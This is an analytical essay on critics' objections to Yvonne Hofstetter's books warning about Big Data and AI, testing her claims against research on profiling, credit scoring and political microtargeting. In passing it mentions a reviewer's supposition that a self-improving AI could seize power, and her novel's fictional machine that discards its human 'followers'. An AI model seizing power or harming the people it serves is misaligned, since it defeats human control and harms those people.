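# Criticism of Yvonne Hofstetter's warnings about AI, and her replies

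## What Hofstetter warned of in her three books

Yvonne Hofstetter, born in 1966, is a German lawyer by training who entered the software business in 1999 and fifteen years later began writing books against much of what that business does. When her first book came out, she was running Teramark Technologies, a data-analysis company near Munich, which she managed until 2019, according to Comma Press's author page *Yvonne Hofstetter*. The broadcaster DW, in *Digital World* (2014), listed her as a lawyer, big data manager and "self-declared artificial intelligence evangelist" who used no social media.

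Hofstetter's *Sie wissen alles* ("They Know Everything", 2014) deals with companies and consumers, *Das Ende der Demokratie* ("The End of Democracy", 2016, in paperback 2018) with citizens and governments, and *Der unsichtbare Krieg* ("The Invisible War", 2019) with conflict between states. The first two books make one continuous argument, and the third applies part of it to war.

### Two books, one argument

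*Sie wissen alles* is about Big Data, very large collections of data, often records of people's behaviour, that computers search for patterns. Hofstetter argues that methods armies and stock traders had used for years were now reaching ordinary people, who would have to fight for their freedom as a result. Harald Gapski's *Big Data und Medienbildung* (2015) quotes the book's central sentence, in which she describes a "second wave of commercialisation" where the technologies of analysis, prediction and manipulation take hold of consumers.

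Hofstetter explained the first wave to an audience in the Bavarian parliament on 11 November 2014, in a lecture later printed as *Die Macht der Algorithmen* (Hofstetter, 2015). The lecture starts with the AWACS, a military surveillance aircraft whose sensors collect many kinds of signals. Computers on board merge these with flight plans and intelligence reports into a picture of who is in the air. The next step, which engineers call the control strategy, is a decision under uncertainty about what to do, for instance whether to shoot down a Russian jet over Latvia or let it pass. She told her listeners to remember the three steps of collecting, analysing and controlling, because the rest of the lecture depends on them.

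In her account, the first wave came after the Cold War, when physicists left the arms industry and took the method to the stock exchanges. By 2014 machines accounted for 80 per cent of trading on the electronic exchanges in the United States, and an American team had counted 18,500 "flash crashes" since 2006, sudden price collapses too quick for the human eye. High-frequency trading still kept spreading, since the exchanges earn money from it. Hofstetter called this a blueprint of what could happen in the second wave. Her case relies heavily on this analogy, and she had no comparable count for consumers, only individual cases and an expectation.

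The 2016 book deals with the consequences for politics. Long stretches of it are fiction, with non-fiction chapters in between. In the story, a researcher named Scott trains a learning machine called Ai as an artificial politician to find out whether machine intelligence and democracy are compatible. The prologue is set in August 2101. An old woman remembers a machine that looked after its "followers" and then disposed of them like used laboratory animals, and an archivist notes 2033 as the year democracy ended. That date is part of the fiction, not a prediction by Hofstetter, and many of the book's most quotable lines are Scott's thoughts. But Hofstetter herself blurs the line between fiction and fact when she writes in the preface that all the characters, even the machine, are figures from real life.

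Her own position is clearest in that preface. She writes that speculation about machines outgrowing and finishing off humanity is in fashion, but that a nearer question is what happens to free societies and self-determined people once ever better AI systems form a network and those who hold power over others get direct access to it. She argues that anyone who does not want people reduced to easily manipulated numbers must ensure now that AI stays humane and under democratic control. In the subtitle's harsher wording, AI takes over politics "und uns entmündigt". Hofstetter uses *Entmündigung* to mean people losing the power to decide for themselves. In German law the word once meant placing an adult under guardianship, so Hofstetter, a lawyer, is unlikely to have chosen it casually.

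### From the smartphone to parliament

Across the two books, Hofstetter argues that devices record behaviour, companies pool the records, and learning software infers traits and intentions from them. In her account, somebody then uses the inferences to influence people, until citizens and parliaments no longer really decide. Some of this is observation and some is forecast, and all of it rests on a judgement about what a human being is. Hofstetter seldom distinguishes between them.

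Hofstetter's 2016 book describes smartphones as measuring devices that can also make phone calls. She lists the iPhone's camera, microphone, accelerometer, light and position sensors, and software that locates the owner even inside a building. The readings go to computers owned by the manufacturers and platforms. These observations are hardly contentious. In the lecture, she also described a shift from data that people hand over when they post or search to data that they never agreed to give. Her examples were heating sensors that collect readings at home and a stranger filming with camera glasses. In 2014 this shift was still a forecast, which she based on a handful of new products.

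Hofstetter warned about the pooling of personal data. She told the parliament that the American data broker Acxiom had compiled dossiers on 700 million people. She also described a system her team had built some fifteen years earlier for the Bavarian state criminal police. It merged records from many police stations to test a suspicion that the drug trade was moving from one city to another. When an old conviction lapsed and had to be removed from the register, the law also required the deletion of any conclusions the system had drawn from it. The deletion system ended up larger and more expensive than the analysis system. Hofstetter said that banks now run the same kind of network analysis on Facebook data and that nobody there talks about deletion, but she didn't name a bank.

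**Inferring** relies on machine learning, software that derives its rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them. Hofstetter illustrated this with a wheelchair from a research project in Lausanne. The patient wears a cap of electrodes and repeatedly thinks "left" until the software has learned to recognise the pattern and steers accordingly. She said that credit scoring similarly draws conclusions from people's behaviour. In her examples, someone who often presses the delete key while filling in an online form may have little education, and someone who makes many long phone calls may be depressed.

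Hofstetter presents the keystroke example with more certainty as the lecture goes on. At first, she says that such a person perhaps has a poorer education and will probably struggle to get a loan in future. A few pages later, she says that keystrokes determine whether a person gets a loan or health insurance, and that things have already "gone that far". She could point to ZestFinance, a credit-scoring firm founded by a former Google employee, as evidence that companies look for such signals. But she gave no figures to show that the signals are accurate or that they settle anyone's application.

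Prediction means inferring what a person is like or will do, while steering means changing what the person does. Hofstetter illustrates the difference in her 2016 book with a hurricane. Researchers fly into the storm and drop sensors into it, and the resulting forecasts lead people on the American east coast to board up their houses or leave. The data change what the residents do, for their own good, but have no effect on the weather. Hofstetter then describes smartphones as sensors that somebody has dropped over our heads. She writes that the large technology companies aim to predict what their users will do and to steer consumers worldwide, and that these consumers are also citizens with rights.

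Hofstetter's standard example of pressure on an individual is an insurance premium. In 2014 she described a colleague who moved to the United States and applied for health insurance. He had worked in the military sector and had no Facebook profile, so the insurer added 15 per cent. By 2017, in *Digitale Revolution, gesellschaftlicher Umbruch*, a column for the Protestant academy in Tutzing, she had turned his case into a general rule that anyone who wants health insurance in the United States and has no online profile pays 15 per cent more.

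A surcharge also works differently from hidden manipulation, since the customer sees the price and can be angry about it. *Digitale Demokratie statt Datendiktatur*, a joint appeal by Helbing, Frey, Hofstetter and six others, concerns hidden manipulation. It warns that society is heading straight for the remote control of citizens by algorithms, through Big Data combined with "nudging", which means guiding people's choices by the way options are presented. Attempts at both kinds of influence existed when Hofstetter wrote, but she had to forecast how well they would work and on how many people.

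**Losing the power to decide.** Hofstetter describes several ways citizens can lose the power to decide. The mildest is convenience, since, as she puts it in the column, I no longer have to make a decision that somebody else makes for me. She argues that surveillance adds conformity, because people who know that every record may count against them stop trying things out, and democracy depends on the variety this produces. She was even suspicious of a German plan for an electronic road toll that would identify cars by their number plates and record their journeys. The revenue seemed so small to her that she thought the real interest lay in personal data and the power to enforce conformity. She also argues that power moves from the state to private firms, which hold both the data and the software. In 2014 she said that even the American intelligence service NSA goes to Google and Facebook for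 its information.

These are all forecasts, and the step from a delete key to a parliament is a large one. Scott's experiment makes the end point vivid by putting a "premier machine" in place of a prime minister, but it cannot be evidence that any parliament is heading there. Hofstetter also writes in the book that neither the path nor the goal of the digital transformation is inevitable. Her remedies range from wider rights to sue over machines to a second, public internet for Europe, as *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported in *Eine stille Revolution*.

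Hofstetter considers the whole sequence a wrong, and not just a nuisance, because of her idea of human dignity. She takes it from Immanuel Kant and from Article 1 of the German constitution, which declares dignity inviolable. In her view, a person is a subject with rights and duties, and an industry that calls personal data the oil of the twenty-first century treats people as a resource to be extracted. She contrasts this European view with an American one that puts liberty first and, in her rather sweeping account of American pragmatism, lets financial success justify everything.

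Someone could accept every observation and still think cheaper insurance is worth giving up some data, and evidence can't settle that disagreement. Hofstetter knew this objection and mentioned younger journalists who would simply open a Facebook account to get cheaper insurance. She answered that everyone pays later, because insurers that accept only low-risk customers leave society to pay for the people they turn away. She said this had happened in American health care.

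### The same machinery between states

*Der unsichtbare Krieg* is less about consumers than about governments attacking each other through the networks on which everyday life now depends. Hofstetter's thesis is largely that digital espionage, sabotage and subversion have become an affordable substitute for war. A government that hires private hackers and internet trolls can deny involvement, which keeps the risk of retaliation low. Because such attacks cost far less than an army, poor states and rising powers also carry them out, which weakens the old balance between states. She does not rule out that one of these attacks could escalate into open war.

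Her opening case is WannaCry, an extortion program that encrypted the data on infected computers and demanded 300 dollars in Bitcoin to unlock it. It began spreading on the morning of 12 May 2017 and reached 99 countries. It struck British hospitals and Russian banks, and the ransom message appeared on display boards in German railway stations. The program exploited a flaw in Microsoft's operating system that the NSA had kept secret for use in its own break-ins, until a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole the information and put it online. In December 2017 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that North Korea was behind the attack.

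The case supports her point about cost well, because a poor state did damage around the world with somebody else's discovery. Hofstetter acknowledges that neglect was also responsible for a good share of the damage. Microsoft had released a patch in March, two months before the attack, but millions of users had not installed it. Public authorities were still running an operating system that had received no maintenance since 2014.

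Her second chapter, on information war, connects this book to the earlier ones. Moscow's operation against the 2016 American presidential campaign, which special counsel Robert Mueller reconstructed, was possible in her view only because of the business models of Facebook and Twitter. Platforms that track people and hold their attention for advertisers can also serve a foreign government. Later chapters discuss autonomous weapons, which could kill without human involvement, and whether the victim of a digital attack may legally hack back. She then turns to the rivalry between the United States, China and Russia, with Europe in the middle.

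From this she develops the idea that war and peace no longer alternate. People may instead be living in a "hybrid" condition, a standstill under constant threat that could turn into physical violence. She presents this tentatively, as an extension of a remark by Hannah Arendt. Elsewhere she is not so cautious, and writes that it is impressively proven that digitalisation is what makes attacks on democratic states possible. The incidents are documented, at least where investigators could attribute them, but the new world order is a forecast, and she thinks technology may hold the most important key to it.

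Hofstetter also treats European values differently in the 2019 book. She had judged Silicon Valley by them in 2014 and 2016, but here she observes that the hope of an ever deeper peace is very European and that other cultures do not share it. She ends by considering how the new technologies could help Europe defend itself.

### Where the objections strike

One objection to these warnings is that they are alarmist, meaning that they present a danger as greater, nearer or more certain than the evidence supports. This objection concerns the tone and certainty of her whole argument, including her habit of dropping a "perhaps" as the argument proceeds. A narrower charge is technological determinism, the view that technology shapes society by its own logic and leaves politics and choice little influence. Critics who make it question her step from what the technology can do to what becomes of citizens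 and parliaments. Critics who think she overrates machine learning question her claims that software can read people accurately and then change what they do. The last objection would stand even if every step of her argument were sound, because it concerns her own position. For most of the years in which she published these warnings, she ran a company that sold data analysis software.

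## Is she alarmist, and does she treat technology as fate?

No named review is known to call any of Hofstetter's three books alarmist. In the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* of 22 October 2016, Jens-Christian Rabe wrote that she was anything but a "größenwahnsinnige Alarmistin" (megalomaniac alarmist). He had met her at the Frankfurt Book Fair, just after *Das Ende der Demokratie* came out, and had at first found the book's dedication to the European Parliament immodest. She seemed to him friendly, with an unusually firm handshake, and almost irritatingly calm given her message.

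Rabe's description does less to clear her of alarmism than it seems to, because it concerns her manner, and a calm and modest person can still overstate a danger. He also praised the writing as sober and precise, and called the book a very good one that puts the reader in a very bad mood. But he accepted her account of what machines can already infer about people without testing any of it, so his article is weak evidence of her accuracy, though good evidence of her tone.

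The 2019 book also got a mostly favourable review from Péter Osman, who discussed the Hungarian translation in June 2022 in a journal of Hungary's intellectual property office. He often disagrees with Hofstetter, but never because she exaggerates the danger, and he recommends the book as exciting, instructive and more than a little frightening. He also gives an example that supports her warning that deepfakes, forged recordings of real people, could set off political conflict or violence. While he was writing, somebody put a deepfake online in which the Ukrainian president announced a surrender, although Ukraine fought on.

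In *Wider Vernunft und besseres Wissen?* (2017), the AI researcher Tarek R. Besold criticized the joint appeal *Digitale Demokratie statt Datendiktatur* (2015), better known as the Digital-Manifest. He called it alarmist rather than alarming and argued that it harmed its own cause.

At least one passage in the manifesto supports Besold's criticism. The manifesto predicted 150 billion networked sensors within ten years, after which the world's data would double every twelve hours. At that rate, the volume would grow a billionfold in fifteen days. Any of the nine authors may have written the sentence, but all of them, including Hofstetter, signed it. No published reply from Hofstetter to Besold has come to light. Because his criticism concerns a joint manifesto, a critic of her own books would need to support the same charge with evidence from those books.

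### The title and the text

Rabe did object to the title of the 2016 book, which he called "reißerisch", or lurid. Hofstetter told him that the publisher had proposed it. That may well be true, but it explains only where the title came from. She accepted it, and the 2018 paperback of Hofstetter's book kept both title and subtitle. (In its opening pages the publisher also reprinted Rabe's verdict that this was a very good book, minus the half of the sentence about the very bad mood.)

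A better defence would be that Hofstetter claims less inside the book than on its cover, which is true to a fair extent. On the cover, democracy is over and AI "takes over" politics, in the present tense. Inside, the corresponding heading is a question, "Demokratie am Ende?" (Is democracy finished?). The sections under it cover "defective" democracy and "disturbed" participation, and her interim verdict is "gefährdete Demokratie" (endangered democracy). She then spends about 45 pages, roughly a tenth of the book, on the way to a humane digital future. She also writes in the preface that AI can undoubtedly help people understand and manage their complicated lives.

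The words "das Ende der Demokratie" appear in the opening pages, as the fictional archivist's note on the year 2033. The cover uses them without that fictional context. Another part of the book, "Kollaps", has more than ninety pages of simulations in which France leaves the eurozone in 2018 and high productivity has destroyed jobs by 2025. France still uses the euro, but a simulation isn't a forecast, so it would be unfair to fault her for a wrong date. Still, she chose dates very close to publication, and they make the danger feel near without any evidence that it is.

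Not all the strong wording is the publisher's. In the first chapter Hofstetter writes that democracy is already on the way to the "Kontrollgesellschaft", a society of control. She says the free, self-determined human being of the Enlightenment is growing senile and is rapidly being pushed aside by a digitised successor, "Homo informaticus". A few pages later she brings up the atomic bomb, writing that hubris and indifference together make the digital transformation an instrument no less dangerous than nuclear fission.

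A defender could attribute the excitement in this chapter to Scott, the invented researcher whose thoughts much of it follows, but not the comparison with the bomb. The narrator says that Scott will come to understand that comparison during his experiment, which implies that the narrator believes it too. Hofstetter gives no measure for comparing the two dangers.

In her newspaper-style writing, Hofstetter speaks in her own voice rather than through invented characters. In a column for the academy in Tutzing, Hofstetter (2017) recalled the East Germans who tore down the Wall because they longed for freedom. Twenty-eight years later, she wrote, the people were enthusiastically giving themselves over to chic new means of total surveillance. Her examples were iCloud, Google Fit, the Facebook timeline and telematics tariffs, which are insurance prices based on recorded behaviour. She called this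 a "Big-Data-Religion". She has a serious point, since people can give away for convenience what others took risks to win. But calling both kinds of surveillance "total" obscures the most important difference between them, which is that East Germans could not opt out of being watched by the secret police.

At the start of her second chapter, Hofstetter cites surveys from around 2015 in which 56 per cent of Germans could not say what digitalisation was and 92 per cent had never heard of Big Data. Someone who believes that a danger is serious and that most people have never heard of it has good reason to warn them forcefully. But the public's lack of knowledge doesn't justify "already" and "no less dangerous", which are claims about certainty and size. Her reply therefore only partly justifies the title.

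### Did she join a chorus?

A warning can also look exaggerated because everyone else is issuing the same one. *Wie Deutschland über Algorithmen schreibt* (Fischer and Puschmann, 2021), a study published by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, tested the impression that the German debate swung between business utopias and social dystopias.

They collected about 18,000 texts on algorithms and AI from January 2005 to June 2020. Roughly 13,000 came from national newspapers and magazines, and the rest from specialist blogs and websites. Software sorted the texts into topics by finding words that tend to occur together. Tone is harder for a computer to judge, so three people hand-coded a random sample of 300 articles and 1,000 tweets. In a trial on 100 texts, two coders agreed well (0.82, where 1 is perfect).

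Of the 300 articles, 42 per cent stressed opportunities and 12 per cent stressed risks. A new product or application usually prompted the article. Business people were quoted most often, in 37 per cent of the articles, compared with 7 per cent for politicians and 4 per cent for civil society. Articles about machines replacing people were rare.

Hofstetter was writing against the prevailing tone, though she was less alone than the totals suggest. Fischer and Puschmann found signs of more balanced coverage in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine*, the *Süddeutsche* and *Die Zeit*, although the numbers were small, while *Bild* and *Handelsblatt* were overwhelmingly positive. Rabe mentions that the late Frank Schirrmacher, an editor of the *Frankfurter Allgemeine* and probably Germany's best-known critic of digitalisation, had called her a key figure in the debate about society's future. The public was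 also more uneasy than the press. In a 2018 survey that Fischer and Puschmann cite, almost two thirds of Germans wanted stricter control of algorithmic systems.

The study undermines the idea that Hofstetter was repeating a fashionable pessimism, but it doesn't settle whether she exaggerated. Her warning could be wrong even if few others shared it, and the press, which quoted companies five times as often as politicians, could have been too optimistic. Her proposals were also unusual. A third of the articles contained some recommendation, but most of these were about teaching people to understand the technology. Control and regulation, which Hofstetter mainly asked for, came up much less often.

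### An unstoppable process, and proposals for stopping it

Many sentences in Hofstetter's writing support the second charge, technological determinism. In the 2016 book, analyses, forecasts and machines "define" the human being anew, and digitalisation turns people into electronic components. Hofstetter writes of the "steering force" of the digital transformation and asks how self-determination and democracy could resist it. Technology is the subject of nearly every verb in these passages, and a reader who saw only these passages would conclude that people decide nothing.

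Two pages after the steering force, however, she writes that digital development is "kein Automatismus", since people create it with their own intelligence and creativity. She then turns to scientists who took responsibility for their work. One is Leó Szilárd, who helped to build the atomic bomb and in July 1945 petitioned President Truman not to use it. Another is the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who became one of AI's sharpest critics. Technologists, she argues, are always the first who can know how risky a new system is, and it is up to them to build in rules that serve society. This is an odd thing to tell people if their choices make no difference. (Szilárd's petition failed, so it is also a reminder that conscience in the laboratory may not be enough.)

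Hofstetter also rejects optimistic determinism. She writes that for a few years, internet users believed the network would automatically bring more democracy. In her account, constant observation by commercial internet companies and state intelligence services makes a society less free.

The manifesto's companion text, *Eine Strategie für das digitale Zeitalter*, by Helbing, Frey and colleagues, with Hofstetter again among the nine authors, is similarly two-sided. It opens by warning that digitalisation is advancing "ungebremst" (without brakes) and endangers democracy "wenn wir sie nicht zügeln" (unless we rein it in), but it also credits Big Data and AI with enormous potential, from personalised health care to sustainable cities. Such a condition is easily lost in summary. FIfF-Kommunikation (2015), a magazine covering computing and society, summarised the manifesto as warning of a process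 that would "inevitably" hollow out democracy. "Inevitably" is the reporter's word, not a quotation from Hofstetter.

Her practical proposals are the strongest evidence against the charge. Rabe lists three from the 2016 book, and remarks that they sound madder in summary than they do on the page:

- a wider right to sue over machines
- an end to the free-service economy, in which people get online services without paying money
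- a second, public internet for Europe

Hofstetter isn't a strict determinist. She proposes several laws to change the outcome, which would make no sense if she thought human decisions made no difference. Rabe teased her for the opposite fault. He found her trust in European politics "fast rührend" (almost touching) and connected it with the tax case against Apple, which had encouraged her. Rabe himself wondered, as he read, whether the technologists' hubris and the public's indifference still left room for a good outcome.

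Hofstetter's proposals show that she thinks the outcome can be changed, but not that she has correctly identified its cause. A critic could still make the weaker objection that she blames the technology for what companies and governments do with it. No critic has been found who puts this objection to her 2016 book in this form, but it applies to her argument and deserves an answer.

Her three proposals partly answer this criticism. Ending the free-service economy targets a business model in which users give data instead of money, and a public internet addresses ownership. The right to sue is a less clear answer. Rabe calls it a right to sue "gegen Maschinen" (against machines), but a machine has no money and makes no promises, so the useful defendant would be the company that runs it.

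She gives economics modest space. Ten pages of the 2016 book deal with the primacy of politics and the power of business. In the final part she spends three pages on redesigning "information capitalism" and then about forty on secure infrastructure and a new kind of regulation. She does discuss economic causes, but her remedies are mostly legal and technical. The public internet also raises a political problem. States would build it, and she herself names intelligence services among those who watch citizens online. Trust in European politics doesn't explain why those states would leave the new network unwatched.

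Her advice to individuals has a similar problem. She told Rabe that people should put up with more inconvenience. She used an old mobile phone that could only make calls and send texts, stayed off Facebook, avoided search engines where possible and connected no household appliances. This advice assumes that people can choose. But in her own story about the colleague and his American health insurance, he paid extra because he stayed off Facebook. If that story is typical, people who abstain are penalized, and only a rule for insurers would change that.

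### The tools and their owners

Osman comes closest to accusing Hofstetter of technological determinism, though he makes the weaker version of the charge. He thinks the subtitle of her 2019 book, on how digitalisation threatens the world's security and stability, needs correcting, because digitalisation is only a set of tools and the danger comes from the forces that use them. He gives the example of a call to battle, which comes from whoever writes and spreads the message rather than from the loudspeaker. Hofstetter writes that technology may be the most important key to the world order of this century. Osman answers with a flat denial borrowed from the novelist Mór Jókai. He says that unless a self-improving AI one day seizes power, the key will always be what the owners of technology want, and today those owners are mostly large corporations.

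He is right that people are responsible for attacks. North Korea's hackers, not "digitalisation", sent WannaCry around the world. But the loudspeaker is a poor comparison for the cheap, deniable attacks Hofstetter describes. A tool that changes who can afford to attack has changed politics, even though somebody still decides to launch each attack. It is reasonable to hold that technology influences politics without determining it.

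Osman himself concedes that the effects of technology may well differ from what its operators intended. Elsewhere in the review he supposes that digitalisation will sooner or later *force* a new paradigm on societies, which is at least as deterministic as anything he objects to in Hofstetter. It is hard to avoid making technology the subject of a sentence, and doing so is weak evidence that a writer believes technology is fate.

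Hofstetter also gives politics more weight in 2019 than his objection suggests. She writes that countries use AI differently according to their political systems, some for economic competitiveness and others for political and military control. She thinks a ban on autonomous weapons is unlikely, and part of her pessimism is about the German government, which does not want to regulate what, in its view, does not yet exist.

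Osman's better criticism is that her politics is crude. She reduces the contest to two systems, neoliberalism and a Chinese dream of world domination, and groups Russia with China. He complains that India appears in the book only as the world's largest, if dysfunctional, democracy, and Brazil only as a country that elected its own Donald Trump. He doubts that the United States, however much it values profit, could risk falling behind in military uses of AI.

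Osman also accuses her of taking sides and letting this affect her statements of fact. One of his examples is her claim that the eastern members of the European Union attack its foundations with "illiberal democracy" and curbs on the press and the courts. Hungary was the obvious case, and Osman was writing in a Hungarian government office's journal, so his complaint about partiality should be treated with some caution too. Her omission of India is easier to check, and it is a real gap in a book about the balance of power between states.

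## Did she overrate machine learning?

Hofstetter's boldest statements about software concern what goes on in people's minds. In *Das Ende der Demokratie*, she writes that digital devices watch us and pass on what we do, think and feel. The blurb, probably written by the publisher, adds that "künstliche Intelligenzen analysieren unsere Absichten" (artificial intelligences analyse our intentions). The book itself explains more modestly that smartphone users give away their intentions when they search for something, send short messages or look up where they are. Someone who searches for flights to Lisbon, for example, is probably planning a trip, and software can infer this without reading their mind.

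Hofstetter also credits software with good judgement. In her 2014 lecture, she told the Bavarian parliament that machines are very good at making decisions under uncertainty. In the 2016 book, Scott plans to let his artificial politician practise on a simulated society. "Das wird zweifellos funktionieren", the text continues (that will undoubtedly work). As often in that chapter, it is hard to tell whether this certainty is Scott's or Hofstetter's.

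Summaries could make the book's claims stronger. The book says that in an "intelligent environment" machines judge and forecast people's everyday behaviour, health and credit risk. Rabe's summary omits the intelligent environment and says machines have "längst" (long since) been doing all this. Neither sentence indicates how often the machines are right, which is what the charge of overrating them depends on.

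### An audience in Munich and a computer scientist

No computer scientist seems to have published this charge against her books. The closest criticism came from the audience at the 2014 lecture, but most of the objections there were about something else.

Markus Blume, media spokesman of the governing CSU's parliamentary group, told Hofstetter that she had painted a picture of horror and that he didn't share her "Dramatisierung". He didn't doubt that the software works, but he worried that frightened Germans would refuse useful technology. His best example depends on finding patterns in large amounts of data. The Bavarian blood donation service had compared tens of thousands of series of blood values and found that it could spot type 2 diabetes much earlier than before.

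Hofstetter answered that the two of them agreed completely. She said she was more alarmed than a layperson because she could see what Google might build from the drone, robot and machine-learning firms it had bought that year. She wanted better technology, not less. Her reply was about what someone could build, and she did not say how well it would work.

Thomas Petri, the state's data protection commissioner, raised a more relevant objection. He said that people sometimes contradict themselves and decide by moral standards, which algorithms perhaps could not yet capture. The discussion moved on before Hofstetter could respond. Carsten Trinitis, who taught high-performance computing at the Technical University of Munich, then said that he didn't think she had dramatised and that her scenarios were quite realistic. His expertise was the most relevant of the three, but he offered no measurements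 either.

The computer scientist Wolfgang Hesse (2020), in *Das Zerstörungspotenzial von Big Data und Künstlicher Intelligenz für die Demokratie*, is more an ally than a critic. He cites Hofstetter's book as raising the question of whether democracy can survive, but quotes only the sentence on its blurb about behaviour and intentions. He then relies instead on the social psychologist Harald Welzer and the sociologists Colin Crouch and Thomas Wagner.

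Hesse describes how the psychologist Michal Kosinski built personality profiles from Facebook "likes", and he calls the possibilities impressive, to put it mildly. But he is more careful than many writers of the time, adding that it is disputed whether such methods decided the 2016 American election for Donald Trump. The story had reached the public through a Swiss magazine article, which appeared in English as *Cambridge Analytica exposed* (2016). The article is introduced as an explanation of how the consultancy Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data to help Trump's campaign, but such help need not have changed the result.

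Later evidence supported Hesse's caution. Britain's Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, ended her investigation of the firm in October 2020 and reported that it had mostly used widely available methods, whose accuracy some of its own staff had doubted. Hofstetter's book came out before the election, so she isn't responsible for the legend that grew up around it.

Hesse is less reliable on machine learning itself. He writes that programs for chess and Go get further by comparing positions with huge stores of saved patterns than by analysing individual moves. AlphaGo, whose victory over Lee Sedol he mentions, instead used neural networks to estimate which moves were promising and then searched through possible continuations.

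### What a profile can tell

Prediction and steering need separate evidence, and the evidence for prediction already existed when Hofstetter gave her lecture. In 2013 Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel published *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*. Their data came from 58,466 American volunteers, who shared their Facebook likes (about 170 each on average), profile details and psychological test results.

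The method was simple by later standards. The researchers made a large table with a row for every person and a column for every page anyone had liked. They condensed the columns into 100 underlying patterns of taste and fitted a statistical model linking these patterns to traits. Then they tested the model on people whose answers it had not used.

For traits with two possible values, they measured accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.85 at telling Democrats from Republicans. Given one randomly chosen member of each party, it can tell which is which 85 times in 100, which is not the same as labelling 85 per cent of individuals correctly. It scored 0.95 at telling African Americans from white Americans, 0.88 at telling gay from heterosexual men, and 0.73 at telling smokers from non-smokers.

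Software could infer some private things from behaviour that looked harmless. Few of the gay users, for example, had liked anything explicitly gay. Hofstetter was right about this early enough for her warning to be useful.

The evidence for "think and feel" was much weaker. For personality and mood, the researchers reported correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Openness to experience, the most predictable of the five personality traits, reached 0.43, and satisfaction with life only 0.17. Squaring these figures gives the share of the differences between people that the likes account for, about 18 per cent for openness and 3 per cent for satisfaction. But even when people took the openness test twice, their two results correlated at only 0.55.

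Hofstetter also said in 2014 that firms use phone habits to establish whether somebody is depressed, but she gave no error rate. In 2018 Johannes Eichstaedt and colleagues, in *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records*, compared the posts of 683 hospital patients with their files, which showed that 114 had a diagnosis of depression. A model using only posts from before the diagnosis scored 0.69 on the same scale as before, roughly as good as a screening questionnaire.

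That is a real signal but a poor basis for a decision about an individual. Suppose that 5 of every 100 loan applicants are depressed, and that a somewhat better tool catches 70 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 30 per cent of the others. It would flag 32 people, only three or four of whom would be depressed. Hofstetter's "establish" was too strong in 2014 and would still be too strong for a tool of this quality.

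The claim about the delete key has more support than one might expect. In *On the Rise of FinTechs* (2020), Tobias Berg and colleagues studied more than 250,000 purchases from a German online furniture shop that let customers pay later. They used ten trivial facts that any website can record, such as device type, the hour of the order and whether the customer had mistyped an email address. Customers who mistyped their email address were much more likely not to pay.

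Together, these ten facts predicted defaults with a score of 0.70, slightly better than a conventional credit bureau's 0.68, and combining the two raised the score to 0.74. Hofstetter's general point, that lenders can learn something from how people fill in a form, was therefore premature in 2014, but evidence from her own country has since supported it. Her stronger claim, that keystrokes determine who gets a loan or health insurance, remains unsupported. With a score of 0.70, a model comparing a borrower who defaults with one who repays still rates the wrong one as riskier three times in ten.

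### Forecasting a life

Identifying a trait that somebody already has is easier than predicting what will happen to them. In the 2016 book, Hofstetter writes that researchers see many parallels between natural phenomena and societies, and have begun to analyse society much as they analyse hurricanes. Scott's experiment depends on this comparison, because a machine can only learn to govern in a simulator if the simulator resembles the real country.

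The best-known test of such forecasts is *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues published in 2020. They used data from a long-running study of 4,242 American families, with almost 13,000 pieces of information per family, collected between a child's birth and age nine. They invited other researchers to forecast six outcomes at age fifteen, including the child's school grades, the household's material hardship and whether the family had been evicted. They withheld some of the actual outcomes, and 160 teams submitted forecasts, many of them using machine learning.

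The results were poor. For hardship and grades, the best forecasts accounted for about 20 per cent of the differences between families, and for the other four outcomes only about 5 per cent. A simple model with four variables chosen by an expert did nearly as well as the models that used more information and computing power.

This counts heavily against the idea that software can predict the course of a person's life, though not against everything Hofstetter said. The families had answered questionnaires, but nobody had tracked their phones. A company with records of millions of people might predict better, especially if it only wants to know who will buy a sofa next month.

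A bad forecast can also do harm. In the lecture, Hofstetter said that a bank had refused to refinance the house of Ben Bernanke, the former head of the American central bank, because he had given up his job, was no longer young and only wrote books and gave lectures. She wanted to show that Bernanke knew whom to ring and that ordinary people don't. But in her story the lender also misjudged a man who could command very large lecture fees. Anyone turned down by mistake still loses the loan, so this part of her warning holds even if the machines are inaccurate. It would be stronger if she dropped the suggestion that they know everything.

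### From a profile to a vote

Even a perfect profile doesn't show that a message will change a vote. If a campaign knows that a woman has always voted Republican, it can predict her next vote very well but, for the same reason, has little chance of changing it. To steer her, it would need to know which message works better on people like her than the best single message for all voters. That message would also have to reach her and still influence her on polling day, after the other side has replied. Only an experiment that randomly selects who sees the message can show whether it changes votes.

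Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), combined 49 field experiments on American campaigns. Their best estimate was that campaigning had, on average, no effect on which candidate people chose. They found exceptions, such as when a campaign invested unusually heavily in finding persuadable voters.

The strongest early evidence for steering people by their profiles comes from shopping. In *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017), Sandra Matz, Kosinski and colleagues matched Facebook advertisements to people's personalities, as inferred from their likes. In one campaign for a beauty retailer, the matched advertisements led to about 50 per cent more purchases than the mismatched ones. But the campaign reached more than three million people and led to 390 purchases, about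 one for every 8,000 people. Dean Eckles and other critics pointed out that Facebook's software had helped to choose who saw which advertisement, so the groups may have differed from the start.

Such small effects can still be profitable. According to DW's *Facebook*, a report on the scandal over 50 million users' data, the company earned 40 billion dollars a year from personalised advertising. That shows how much advertisers will spend, but while one customer in 8,000 can be enough for a retailer, a candidate usually needs a larger effect.

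Microtargeting means sending different messages to small groups or individuals according to their inferred traits. Ben Tappin and colleagues tested its use in politics in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (2023). They pretested advertisements on policy issues and used machine learning to pick the most promising one for each person. In their first study this worked at least 70 per cent better than the alternatives, though mainly on one of two issues. Choosing by several traits brought no measurable benefit over choosing by one.

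A year later, in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts had the language model GPT-4 write the messages. Among 8,587 participants, messages tailored to the reader's details raised agreement by 4.8 percentage points, and untailored messages raised it by 6.2. The difference was small enough to be chance, so the study found no benefit from using personal data.

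### Chatbots that argue

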